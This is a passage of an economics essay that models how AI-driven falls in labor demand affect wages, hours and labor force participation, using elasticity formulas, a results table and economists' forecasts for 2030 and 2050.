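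Esposito and Zhang choose σ with the Swedish and American lottery studies in mind, and they cite a propensity of around −0.5 for the United States. But even with σ at 1, their model gives a propensity of only −0.33. Matching the after-tax American figure of −0.42 would require a σ of about 1.45, which would make hours fall further.

In one version of the model, the efficiency gain arrives all at once and firms need time to expand their sales. Wages initially fall by 9.2 percent and hours by 4.6 percent, and hours recover after about three years. If the gain instead spreads over seven years, which the paper describes as closer to how businesses are adopting AI, hours never fall by more than about a quarter of a percent.

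The 4.6 percent drop in hours depends on the household owning the firms. By the rule above, a 9.2 percent wage cut can reduce hours that much only if consumption falls by about half a percent. The household loses wages but gains nearly as much in profits, so it has little reason to make up for the loss by working more. A family with no shares or savings would have to cut its spending. It would work about 1.5 percent fewer hours with σ at 0.6, but about 1 percent more with the American income effect.

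### One fall in demand, three elasticities

The feedback formula from the third section shows how much a fixed labor force distorts a model's results. It needs the labor demand elasticity for the whole economy, n, which that section set at 0.5 for illustration. Korinek and colleagues' assumptions imply a higher value:

n = (substitution between tasks + capital supply elasticity × labor share) / capital share

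Their elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. With a capital supply elasticity of 3 and the income shares from before AI, n is (0.5 + 3 × 0.6) / 0.4, or 5.75. It would be 1.25 if the amount of capital were fixed. When more people want to work, investors provide more equipment for them, so the wage hardly falls. The feedback between wages and labor supply is therefore weaker in their model than in the third section's examples.

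It is strongest when capital is scarce, which is also when AI is most likely to lower the average wage. In the extreme scenario with a capital supply elasticity of 1, the average wage is 9.2 percent below the no-AI path, and the labor share falls to 41.2 percent. At that labor share, n is about 1.5, so a fall in labor demand of 0.15 in logs lowers the wage by 9.5 percent if labor supply is fixed, close to the model's 9.2 percent.

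The evidence in earlier sections gives a wide range for the uncompensated elasticity of total labor supply, e, from −0.17 to 0.37. The low value is the sum of a compensated elasticity of 0.25 and the American after-tax income effect of −0.42. The high value is the sum of a compensated elasticity of 0.55 and the Swedish income effect of −0.18. The middle value, 0.10, is the sum of 0.40 and −0.30.

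People may also receive extra income from capital or transfers. Let T be that income as a fraction of their pay, and m the marginal propensity to earn. Then

change in log wage = −(d + m × T) / (n + e)

change in log labor = e × change in log wage + m × T

where d is the fall in demand. Because m is negative, extra income reduces the amount of labor people offer and so limits the fall in the wage. The last three rows of the table set T at 0.1.

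| Labor supply | Wage | Total work | Total pay | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −9.5% | 0% | −9.5% | 41.2% |
| Low elasticity | −10.7% | +1.9% | −8.9% | 40.9% |
| Middle elasticity | −8.9% | −0.9% | −9.8% | 41.3% |
| High elasticity | −7.7% | −2.9% | −10.4% | 41.6% |
| Low, with extra income | −7.8% | −2.8% | −10.4% | 41.6% |
| Middle, with extra income | −7.2% | −3.7% | −10.6% | 41.7% |
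| High, with extra income | −6.8% | −4.3% | −10.8% | 41.8% |

The labor share barely changes from row to row. Total pay also varies little, because when people work less, those still working earn more per hour. Revenue from a single-rate payroll tax would fall in proportion to total pay, by 9 to 11 percent in every row. A model that holds labor supply fixed gives nearly the same results.

The wage varies more, from 6.8 to 10.7 percent below the no-AI path. Total work varies most relative to the fixed-labor model's prediction of no change. It could rise or fall if people receive no extra income, but it falls by 3 to 4 percent at all three elasticities if they receive extra income worth a tenth of their pay.

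In this scenario, output is 21 percent above the no-AI path, and capital income is higher by about 31 percent of no-AI GDP. That extra income, a tenth of workers' pay, is only about a sixth of the increase in capital income. If workers received the whole increase, the formula with the middle elasticity implies that they would work about 17 percent less and that the wage would end up slightly above the no-AI path. The formula is suited to much smaller changes, and some of the money would have to replace worn-out equipment. But the calculation shows that who receives the capital income could affect total work more than the wage elasticity does.

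Government transfers could create the same problem for the model. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in their main extreme scenario, keeping office workers' income at its no-AI level would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. In their model, such a transfer wouldn't change how much anyone works, but the lottery and cash-transfer studies suggest that it would.

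### When a fixed labor force is a fair approximation

Assuming a labor supply elasticity of zero is reasonable for the average wage up to 2030, because zero lies within the range of elasticities above, not far from the middle value. If capital is as easy to add as Korinek and colleagues assume in their main scenarios, the wage depends little on labor supply anyway.

People entering the labor force may also offset some of the exits. In the main extreme scenario, pay is 11.5 percent below the no-AI path in cognitive occupations and 34 percent above it in all others. With a participation elasticity of 0.25, about 3 percent of cognitive workers would leave the labor force, or 2 out of every 100 workers in the economy. Higher pay in other occupations would draw in almost 3 people for every 100 workers. The labor force would stay about the same size, but its makeup would change as accountants left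 and retired electricians and people with no office experience joined.

Fewer people would probably join the labor force than this suggests, because many of those outside it can't work or lack the skills for the jobs whose pay is rising.

The approximation gets worse as the pay cut gets larger. If wages adjust at once in the extreme scenario, cognitive pay falls 42 percent below the no-AI path, partly because the model assumes no one stops working when pay falls. With an elasticity of 0.25, about 13 percent of cognitive workers would stop working at that wage, which would push it back up.

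The time horizon also matters because few people can make big changes to their working lives within four years, but over two or three decades they can retire earlier, stay in school longer or live on investments. A model of the economy in 2050 that holds the labor force constant leaves out much of what households could do.

### What economists expect by 2050

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, along with other groups, to forecast the US labor force participation rate, which was about 62 percent in early 2026. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists gave forecasts for three levels of AI progress by 2030. On average, they gave a 14 percent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

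| Economists' median forecast of participation | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| All things considered | 61.0% | 58.3% |

Labor force participation falls by 7 percentage points by 2050 with rapid AI progress and by 2.8 points with slow progress. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference, about 10 million people, to AI. They describe this as roughly half of the larger fall, though it is 60 percent.

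The calculation treats the slow scenario as if it showed what would happen without AI. But the Congressional Budget Office expects participation to average 62.1 percent between 2046 and 2050, almost the same as now, so the economists expect much lower participation than the government's forecasters do, even if AI progresses slowly. Some of the economists may expect AI to reduce participation in that scenario too, in which case 4.2 points is too low an estimate of AI's effect.

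The economists are very unsure about the rapid scenario. When Karger and colleagues combine each economist's uncertainty with the disagreements among them, the middle 80 percent of the forecasts for labor force participation in 2050 runs from 44.8 to 64.7 percent. Tens of millions of people would have left the labor force at the low end of that range, while participation would be higher than today at the high end. The other groups gave similar medians for 2050, at 54.0 percent for AI experts, 54.6 percent for people with a record of accurate forecasting, and 57.7 percent for the general public.

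If AI progresses rapidly, the economists' median forecast for unemployment is 6 percent in both 2030 and 2050, much lower than in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. But the two sources imply similar employment in 2030. In the extreme scenario, 62 percent of adults are in the labor force and 11.9 percent of those are unemployed, so about 55 percent of adults have jobs. The economists' forecasts imply about 56 percent, because they expect more people without work to leave the labor force. The scenarios still differ greatly in output, which grows by about 15 percent a year by 2030 in the extreme scenario but only about 3.3 percent in the economists' forecast.

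### A forecast doesn't explain why people leave

A forecast participation rate of 55 percent doesn't by itself show whether people turned down low pay, couldn't find jobs, or became rich enough to stop working.

Lower pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 4.2-point drop in participation attributed to AI equals about 7 percent of the people who would participate if progress were slow. With an elasticity of 0.25, wages would have to fall by about 25 percent to make that many people leave. Yet the same economists' median forecast for the typical household's real income in 2050 is $100,000 with rapid progress, compared with about $92,000 with slow progress.

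That extra income could explain part of the fall. If all of it came from capital or transfers, a two-adult household would get about $4,000 more per adult each year. Based on the lottery studies, this would lower employment by 1 to 3.5 percentage points. Some of the extra income would surely be wages, though, so the true effect would be smaller.

So lost jobs must account for some of the decline the economists expect. When they explained their participation forecasts in writing, they most often mentioned AI replacing workers, people moving to other work and retraining, the aging population, and past trends.

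Their policy forecasts support the same conclusion. The economists expect a program that guarantees everyone a job at $15 an hour or more to raise participation in 2030 by 1 to 2 percentage points. A guaranteed job would bring people back only if they wanted to work and couldn't find anything as good. They also expect that giving every adult $1,000 a month would lower participation by 2 points, about half the fall in employment in the guaranteed-income trial. A smaller effect is plausible because a 15 percent sales tax would fund the payments, so many households would pay much of the money back in tax.
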